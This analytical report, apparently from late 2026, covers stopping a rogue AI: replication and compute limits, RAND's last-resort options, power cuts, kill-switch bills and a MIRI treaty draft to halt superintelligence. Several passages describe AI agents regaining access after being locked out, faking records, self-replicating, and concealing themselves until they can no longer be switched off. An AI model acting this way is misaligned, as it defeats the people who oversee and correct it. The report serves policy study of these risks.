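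The number of copies can't double forever, because each copy needs hardware. The example cluster described earlier ran 150,000 copies on the equivalent of about 125,000 H100 chips. At that rate, a million copies would need about 830,000 chips, roughly half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use about 580 megawatts. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, for example, they would cost $40 million a day. Most suitable chips are in large data centres owned by known companies, so it would be hard to take over that many without anyone noticing. If the 1,000 surviving copies could find hardware for only 50,000, they would stop multiplying after fewer than six doublings.

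These limits are looser than they look. A model with a tenth as many active parameters needs about a tenth as many chips. Running each copy at 10 tokens per second instead of 100 reduces the number about tenfold again, and the copies would still think slightly faster than a person. With both changes, a million copies would need only about 8,300 chips by the same rule of thumb, which ignores memory. The copies would be slower and probably less capable, but people would still have to find a million of them. A stored file of weights needs no chips until someone runs it, so if a model's weights are public, the model could be running again the day after people shut down every copy.

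In 2024 three METR researchers, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, analysed the danger of AI populations sustaining themselves in this way, which they called "rogue replication". At about that time, models' success rates were under 5% on tests of the necessary skills run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They rose to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in late 2025 were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed outside its simplified tests, and had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without prompting.

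In the July attack, OpenAI's agents got back into systems after the company had locked them out, so the part about keeping access now looks out of date. But breaking into a server is much easier than running a large model on it unnoticed. The attack shows progress on one of the hard steps, but it doesn't show that agents could complete all of them.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens people on a catastrophic scale. He looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice, with worldwide effect. He examined electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

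The electromagnetic pulses would come from nuclear weapons exploding high above the Earth. They would induce high voltages in wires and might destroy unprotected electronics. Where the pulse is strongest, even a one-centimetre wire would pick up about 500 volts. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, and the voltage to about 50. Modern electronics also often have some protection against static. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

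The strong part of each pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. He estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The military would have to space them out so that the atmosphere could recover.

Detonating nuclear weapons to disable the AI with electromagnetic pulses would probably hurt people more than the AI. The pulses could wreck power grids, and the detonations would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. An AI with shielded machines and backups might recover sooner than the people fighting it. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all be met at once. If the authorities knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut the power there.

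Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and work together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which paths traffic can take. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
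- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this option more practical. Most lookups would fail after about a day. However, a capable AI could simply use the numerical addresses, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.
- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. It would never stop all of it, because satellites and private links would remain.

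All three would interfere with finance, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of power and water plants, and none would delete any copies of the AI. People would also have to organise the hunt for the remaining copies without the internet. This could easily hamper them more than the AI, because software can keep running where it is, while a response team that can't send messages may not function at all.

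The third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread quickly and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. The hunter would have an advantage because its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But the hunter might need to be as unrestricted as the rogue AI to compete with it, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. Even a built-in off switch is a risk, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

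Vermeer considers these hunter programs more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built one for this purpose. He suggests releasing hunters first, then shutting down the internet, and using nuclear pulses only if everything else has failed. Hunters have to come first because they can't spread through a network that people have already switched off. Gruetzemacher thinks the programs would be more useful for clearing up after containment than for containment, since they wouldn't immediately cut the rogue AI off from anything.

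Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution to an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention all the more important. His conclusion doesn't cover local measures or anything that needed long negotiations, which he deliberately left out. He thinks governments that had planned together in advance would have better choices. The study is a preliminary analysis rather than a test, but the main weaknesses it identifies don't depend on fine details, since the internet does have thousands of routes and nuclear states would notice the explosions.

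### Cutting the power to a data centre

Switching off particular buildings is much less destructive, and it would work best against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough.

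Officials would first have to find out where the system was running. If a company refused to switch its machines off, the realistic way to force it would be through the courts. Colgan and colleagues regard cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best. Data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection, and it would keep a rogue AI running too. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

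A willing company could stop the machines much faster, because its staff know which ones to stop and can get past the backup supply. This measure therefore depends heavily on the company's cooperation, and is weakest when the company denies that anything is wrong or, like OpenAI for several days in July, doesn't know.

### Why people might keep the systems running

By the time a shutdown became necessary, many organisations might be unable to manage without the systems. A hospital might use them to schedule operations and order medicines, and a bank to detect fraud. An army might need them to interpret sensor data, and would be reluctant to switch them off before its rivals did. This dependence could grow gradually, with no single decision that anyone would want to reverse. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI industry planners expect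 politicians to find a slowdown difficult partly because so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure.

The side effects of a response could be worse than the incident. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital networks for days could disrupt supply chains on a scale nobody has seen, and that a widespread power cut would endanger people on life support. He therefore sorts responses into three classes. The mildest affects at most one data centre, the next restricts networks and groups of data centres, and the most severe shuts down infrastructure such as power across whole regions. His rule is that the harm from the incident should be at least comparable to the harm from the response.

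A simple calculation shows how hard it would be to apply that rule in time. Let C be the cost of a shutdown, H the harm it could prevent, p the probability that the alarm is real and w the probability that the shutdown would work. Acting is worthwhile, on average, if

p > C ÷ (w × H).

Suppose an out-of-control AI would do 20 times as much harm as a shutdown, and a shutdown has an 80% chance of working. Leaders should then act if the alarm is more than 6.25% likely to be real. If they wait for better evidence while the AI spreads, and the chance of success falls to 40%, that threshold rises to 12.5%. But most alarms with a 7% chance of being real would be false, and a government that had already cut off its own banks twice over false alarms would find it hard to order a third shutdown.

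Several companies and states would also have to act together. If eight organisations each had a 90% chance of shutting down their systems within six hours, and their delays were independent, the chance of all eight succeeding would be only 43% (0.9⁸). If one failed to act and 10% of the copies ran on its machines, those copies could restore the original number in just over three doublings, as long as they found enough hardware.

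*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to test how officials might handle such a crisis. Current and former US officials, RAND staff and other analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and robots and damaged water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible, and that the agents had spread around the world and begun taking control of factories.

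Before that news arrived, the players' biggest difficulty was that the sensible responses conflicted. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. A week's delay is plausible, since OpenAI took longer than that to recognise its own agents' work in July. In that time, a government that guessed wrong might have made cooperation with China much harder.

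Players in every exercise doubted whether the United States could shut down the affected machines. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and some might come from abroad. The players asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China that officials had already practised using. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and computer networks it would need to respond. In the two exercises that discussed the public's role, players couldn't agree whether to ask people to destroy dangerous machines themselves, because people might also destroy things everyone needed.

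Smith and colleagues' scenario starts after the agents have spread widely, so it can't show how likely that is. It is better evidence of what officials would lack in a real emergency, especially because the same gaps kept appearing with different players.

### Emergency plans and kill switches

Few governments seem to have detailed plans for stopping AI systems that are already out of control. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This makes AI a concern for disaster managers, but being listed in the plan doesn't mean that they have a rehearsed procedure.

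Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments had no shared way to recognise a loss of control, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers set escalation rules and practise them, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns. They also warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

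Setting a threshold for government action can be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning scale with five levels. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in deployed systems, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and options for containment are limited, so a government that waited for level 5 would act too late. The July attack caused measurable harm and some agents faked records, but it began in a test rather than in a deployed product, so two reasonable officials could rate it differently.

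In July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, members of both main US parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use such switches, what the switches would turn off, or when using them would be justified. A company's switch can also shut down only the copies that the company still controls.

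Members of Britain's House of Lords called for similar emergency powers (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This is a fair point about one country acting alone, but if every country reasoned this way, none would have the legal powers it needed when they had to act together.

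Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been holding exercises on what might follow a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. Much of the planning, though, concerns the political reaction and how to educate members of Congress. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable.

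### The case for resilience

If people can't rely on stopping a rogue AI quickly, they can try to make sure society survives both the AI and the attempt to stop it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think human institutions will largely determine how quickly its effects arrive, which would leave time to strengthen those institutions.

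Others reach a similar position from different starting points. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may keep happening, so countries need to be able to absorb them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win or slow an AI race.

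Gruetzemacher separates two kinds of preparation. The first keeps people in physical control. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from a system that people control, and power plants could have manual shutdowns that no software can override. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence can't get around, so that people don't have to outwit it. The second makes a shutdown less harmful, through reserves of food and medicine, spare power equipment and plans for keeping governments running. In the calculation above, halving the harm from a shutdown would lower the threshold from 6.25% to about 3.1%, so leaders could act on weaker evidence and therefore sooner.

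He adds that an AI considering a takeover might be deterred if it expected people to be willing and able to switch off the infrastructure. The threat would deter only a system that weighs its chances, and only if it were credible, which again depends on people being able to survive a shutdown.

Most of these preparations would also help with storms, wars and ordinary cyberattacks, which is a good practical argument for resilience. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues more broadly that defences that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against a criminal or a government misusing one. According to the post, such defences would also remove the existential danger from freely available models, which aligning any one company's model wouldn't do.

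The defences have to be nearly complete, which is difficult. Gruetzemacher says that work on resilience is politically tractable and could start now, but that it is unclear which organisation could manage the search for every route to an irreversible loss of control. Requiring special hardware in every robot in the world would be a large regulatory project, and even perfect hardware wouldn't stop an AI from persuading the people who hold the keys.

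Better backups, food reserves and other forms of resilience make more failures survivable, which gives people more chances to learn by trial and repair. They probably help most with failures of moderately capable AI systems. If so, they would save many lives without much changing the odds of surviving a loss of control over superintelligent systems.

### How capable a system each measure could stop

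Vermeer and Gruetzemacher don't give a capability level at which each measure fails, but the assumptions behind the measures suggest rough limits.

| Measure | Could work while the AI | Would probably fail once the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops the programs | Runs only on the developer's machines | Has copies elsewhere or has disabled the controls |
| Cutting power to data centres | Needs a few sites that people can identify | Is spread over many unknown sites |
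| Disrupting the internet | Needs normal connections to spread and coordinate | Can find other routes or plan ahead for isolation |
| Hunter programs | Is no better at hacking than programs people can control | Outclasses every program people can control |
| Electromagnetic pulses | Depends on unprotected electronics and the public grid | Has shielded machines and its own power |
| Hardened infrastructure | Has to attack through software | Can persuade or replace the people in charge |

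Gruetzemacher considers how established a system has become as well as how capable it is, and describes a short period just after a very capable AI escapes when it still depends on a few machines that people could find. Cutting the power to those machines might stop it. A weaker system could be harder to remove if thousands of its copies had already spread to scattered devices. A few days' delay in responding could therefore make as much difference as a new generation of models.

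The limits could arrive in a different order from the one in the table, because a system might be superb at hacking and still need a large, obvious data centre. But a system clever enough to understand these measures would have good reason to avoid drawing attention until it no longer depended on anything people could switch off. Until then, it would appear to be under control, so nobody would have grounds to order a shutdown.

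## Proposals for a treaty against building superintelligence

If people can't count on stopping a superintelligent system once it is out of control, they could agree not to build one until they know how to make it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reach this conclusion from the argument that there will be no second attempt. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers turned it into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

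The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't safely test for this ability, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits things that inspectors can count, mainly chips and the operations used in training.

### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
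| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 further operations on an existing model | Prohibited |

Suppose a university laboratory owns 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they perform about 1.58×10^16 operations per second. They would reach the monitoring threshold in

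10^22 ÷ (1.58×10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

Training a model up to the draft treaty's limit would take two years on the laboratory's chips. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 operations to train, which is over the limit, so the draft would have banned it. The same training would take six years on the laboratory's chips. The example cluster that could run 150,000 copies of a model would cross the limit in about nine hours.

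Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit training to 10^24 operations per model. They set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better methods get more capability out of the same computation. AI companies would have to stop training new leading models immediately. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models but couldn't train them much further.

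### Chips, research and inspectors

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, move it into a declared facility, and register its location and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and get approval before moving chips. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

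At each facility, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could measure power use, install cameras, or repeat a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs far more communication than running a finished model. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

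This part of the draft is now out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers about twice as fast. Inspectors would now need to know what models are being used for, as well as whether anyone is training them. Scher and colleagues warned that use would be harder to check than training, and that checking it might become impossible.

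The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training over many small sites, or improve AI chips. It allows work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. This may be manageable, since the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Such measures have precedents. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

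Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because AI improves through both more computing power and better methods, so if only one were limited, AI could keep improving through the other.

### Enforcing the halt and ending it

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could order up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in any member country, which would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council would act only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. To partly make up for this, both countries would run their own intelligence operations, and members could act on the findings.

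Members would normally start with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and stop once the threat was over. The other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

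The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods will work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Development might then continue in a single, internationally monitored project.

The first two conditions would be hard to meet. During the halt, researchers would mostly be limited to studying models too weak to disempower humanity, so the first superintelligence built afterwards would still be a first critical try. However, the extra decades could give people time to prepare and to develop better ways to read a model's aims.

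Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open hotlines and warn each other of large training runs. They would test ways of verifying limits before agreeing to any.

### The Statement and the campaigns

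A much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence, has attracted far more support. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, launched it in October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first to sign, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon from the American right and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories by November.

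The Statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists or what would happen to a country that ignored the ban. That probably helped it attract such different people. In The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Soares also signed, though according to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he would have written a different statement. The 50,000 signatures therefore show wide unease about superintelligence, but signing doesn't imply support for MIRI's draft.

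The campaign group ControlAI approaches legislators directly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed the group's statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and the MPs among them make up about 7% of the Commons. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the Bloc Québécois MPs support, asks the government to negotiate an international ban under a "trust but verify" regime.

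ControlAI also bases an argument on the July attack on Hugging Face. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) points out that developers can't make AI safe just by testing models and refusing to release the dangerous ones, because an agent may break out during the test. This is a good reason to regulate what companies do before release, but a weaker argument for banning training, since better isolation might have stopped that attack.

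In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence in the United States, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

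President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Other leaders there called for reining in the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation needed practical solutions. By late 2026 a ban had supporters in several parliaments, but MIRI's draft depends on the United States and one other country, and Trump was promising to win the race.

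### Whether control is impossible in principle

MIRI's researchers want to halt the development of superintelligence until people know how to align it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks people will never know how. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that no method could give people full control of a superintelligent system, and if he is right, the halt should be permanent.

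One of his arguments is a paradox about an AI that must follow every order exactly and is ordered to disobey. If it obeys, it is disobeying, and if it doesn't, it has ignored an order. This shows that no system can follow every possible order. But a soldier couldn't carry out an order to disobey either, and armies still control soldiers. Being able to shut an AI down doesn't require it to follow contradictory orders.

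He also draws on limits in the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, proved in the 1950s, implies that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do some specified thing, such as send a forbidden message. But developers don't need to judge every program, because they can reject any they can't verify. Engineers already prove useful properties of some software by writing it in a form that allows a proof. However, nobody knows how to build a superintelligence in such a form, and today's models aren't built that way.

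Yampolskiy's argument from prediction is closer to the practical problem. He argues that if people could predict everything a superintelligence would do, they would be as intelligent as it is. That is plausible, but people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A chess player who can't foresee a strong program's next move can still be confident that the program will win and that it won't illegally add a queen. The comparison is limited because a chess program can only make legal moves, while a superintelligence acting in the world would have many more options.

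His strongest argument is that the risk of losing control accumulates over time. A system with even a 0.1% chance of escaping control each year has a 63% chance of escaping within a thousand years. People would have to keep improving their control to prevent this, and they would have to rely on AI systems to do so.

Together, these arguments suggest that nobody can guarantee perfect, permanent control. They don't rule out a particular superintelligence that reliably wants what people want, or one that people could control well enough for long enough. Even Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about AI, thinks alignment is possible in principle. Yampolskiy's case works better as a warning against demanding proof of safety and then accepting something weaker. It is less convincing as a proof that the halt must be permanent.

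### Cheaper training and hidden chips

The draft would leak even if every country obeyed it. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 after

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

The laboratory with 16 chips could then train it in a week without telling anyone. To delay this for 30 years, progress in methods would have to slow to about 17% a year. Such a model isn't dangerous now, but the same trend would bring more capable models within reach of small clusters.

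This is the main reason for restricting research. The treaty's technical staff could also lower the thresholds, but then inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. A single discovery could also leave even the lowered thresholds too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few special chips, and the draft treaty wouldn't reliably stop it.

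A government could also cheat by hiding a cluster of chips. The table shows what such a cluster could do at the laboratory's speed per chip, and how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Possibly quite hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
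| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably easy |

A cheat could break the limit in less than two weeks with a cluster that inspectors might never find. But about 30 models had already used more than 10^25 operations in training by 2025, and getting well beyond existing models would take years or a cluster large enough for intelligence services to notice. Provided that training methods don't improve much, verification looks much more promising against a secret attempt to overtake the world's best models than against small violations.

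A country that cheats openly is harder to deal with. The chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could together perform 10^27 operations in about a week at the same speed. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there could then be little time to stop a country that abandoned the treaty. They suggest that countries could install switches to disable one another's clusters, or keep important hardware in third countries. Either measure would make the treaty safer, but it would be harder to get countries to sign.

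### Power and war

Inspectors with access to data centres and officials who keep lists of AI researchers could be useful to an authoritarian government. The draft treaty also gives two countries a veto over what everyone else may train. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a company succeeds in building an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with few ways for anyone to remove them. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the treaty's powers would be in place long before the danger they are meant to prevent.

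Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, presents the treaty as a defensive coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Such a coalition depends on governments agreeing about the threat. A country that thinks superintelligence would be safe, or that it could control one, would see an attack on its data centres as an ordinary act of war, and it might have nuclear weapons. Countries outside the treaty would have made no promise not to retaliate.

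The precedents for enforcing such a treaty are not very encouraging. Scher and colleagues cite the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites, and North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons despite sanctions. Governments can also act on bad evidence, as the United States and its allies did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. It may be harder to tell what a data centre is computing than whether a country has a weapons factory.

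An explicit threat might still prevent a war if everyone believed it and nobody tested it. Without a treaty, a government frightened by a rival's progress might attack anyway, and the draft's limits on when and how to attack wouldn't apply. The draft could therefore make war less likely between members that fear superintelligence, but more likely between them and a powerful country that doesn't.

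### The cost of waiting

Amodei thinks a halt would be neither feasible nor desirable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stops, others will build the same thing nearly as fast, and if all democratic countries stop, authoritarian ones will continue. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and anyone could do little to enforce a deal. He prefers to deny authoritarian countries chips, which might give democracies a few years to develop AI more carefully.

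Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by the United States alone would achieve little, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But Amodei's argument depends on China refusing a verified deal, while MIRI's depends on China's leaders accepting one if they understood the danger. Nobody has tested either assumption in serious negotiations.

Amodei also expects enormous benefits from AI. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The draft would keep existing models and allow specialised medical AI, so the world would still get some of these benefits, but it could easily lose the largest part.

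About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year halt meant giving up AI that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 60 million lives would be lost. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If the AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the threshold would be 3.75 points. Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger. However, a halt that only moved the race to secret military projects might not reduce the risk at all.

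### MacAskill and the defenders of a halt

The philosopher Will MacAskill objects to the halt in a short review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks it is extremely unlikely to happen and a distraction from more practical work. He also thinks it might backfire if governments did it badly. If the leading companies stopped and the others caught up, there would be more competitors when the race began again. He would rather use each generation of AI to help align the next, and he thinks most of the useful learning will happen while AI is roughly as capable as people.

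Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that this relied on too many uncertain things: progress staying gradual, AI research not speeding up too much, and even the least careful companies acting responsibly. He took MacAskill to be asking governments to stand back while companies raced, but MacAskill said this wasn't his view. MacAskill wants governments to monitor computing power and to be able to slow AI down later, and he expects AI to speed up its own development a great deal. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1–10%, and favours many different measures that each reduce it a little.

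By the end, the two sides agreed on more than the first exchange suggested, including the need to track chips. They still disagreed about whether anything short of a halt would make much difference. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that smaller measures wouldn't. A commenter replied by asking why anyone should be confident that they would be enough.

Their estimates of the risk explain much of this, and each side's strategy is reasonable given its own estimate. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a treaty by five percentage points, and the treaty would cut the risk of takeover to 2%. If the risk without a treaty is 10%, the campaign reduces it by 0.4 points on average, while safety research that removed a tenth of the risk would reduce it by one point. If the risk without a treaty is 95%, the campaign reduces it by about 4.7 points on average, and safety research would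 have to remove a twentieth of the risk to match that. MIRI's researchers doubt that it would remove even that much.

MacAskill also worries that calls for a halt put off people who might support other safety work. He recalled a potential donor who took AI takeover seriously but refused to fund AI safety because he thought it meant stopping AI, which he considered dumb. One anecdote can't show how common this is. ControlAI, however, has won over some legislators with a blunt message about superintelligence.

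### Danger from AI that obeys

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that both sides pay too much attention to whether superintelligence would obey, and that the basic danger is the power it would give to whoever uses it. A system that understands biology well enough to cure diseases would also understand how to cause them. Safeguards could make one company's model refuse a dangerous request, but somebody else could build a model without them or remove them from a model whose weights are public.

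His example is a cult that wants to end the world. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and tried to use chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders wanted, partly because its attacks worked badly. A superintelligent adviser could give such groups the competence they have lacked.

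The argument depends on there being a cheap and simple way to kill most of humanity, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". He says nobody knows of one yet, and there may not be one. He thinks the best reply is that people usually deal with dangerous technologies as they appear. For instance, they could control the equipment for making viruses and use superintelligence for defence. He expects this to work at first, but doubts that institutions could keep up if discoveries came very fast. Attack can also be much easier than defence.

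Nielsen's argument supports delay, but it also implies that a halt would be harder to end. He thinks much alignment work brings the danger closer by helping companies build more powerful systems, without making the world safer from the technologies those systems could discover. Scher and colleagues partly address this by including controls on misuse among their conditions for lifting the halt. But their draft also encourages specialised AI for science, which might find a recipe for ruin without being superintelligent. Even if researchers solved alignment, governments would still have to decide who could give a superintelligence orders, and how to stop others from building superintelligences that obey them.

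## Proposals to slow development and inspect the developers

Governments could also let companies keep building more capable AI, but only as fast as people can find and fix the failures of each generation. Supporters call this "pacing". It appeals to people who expect to learn a lot from weaker systems, because it would give them more time to study each one. It also requires independent inspectors inside the companies, since nobody can tell from a company's products whether it has slowed development.

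### The letter from AI company employees

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the speed of that process.

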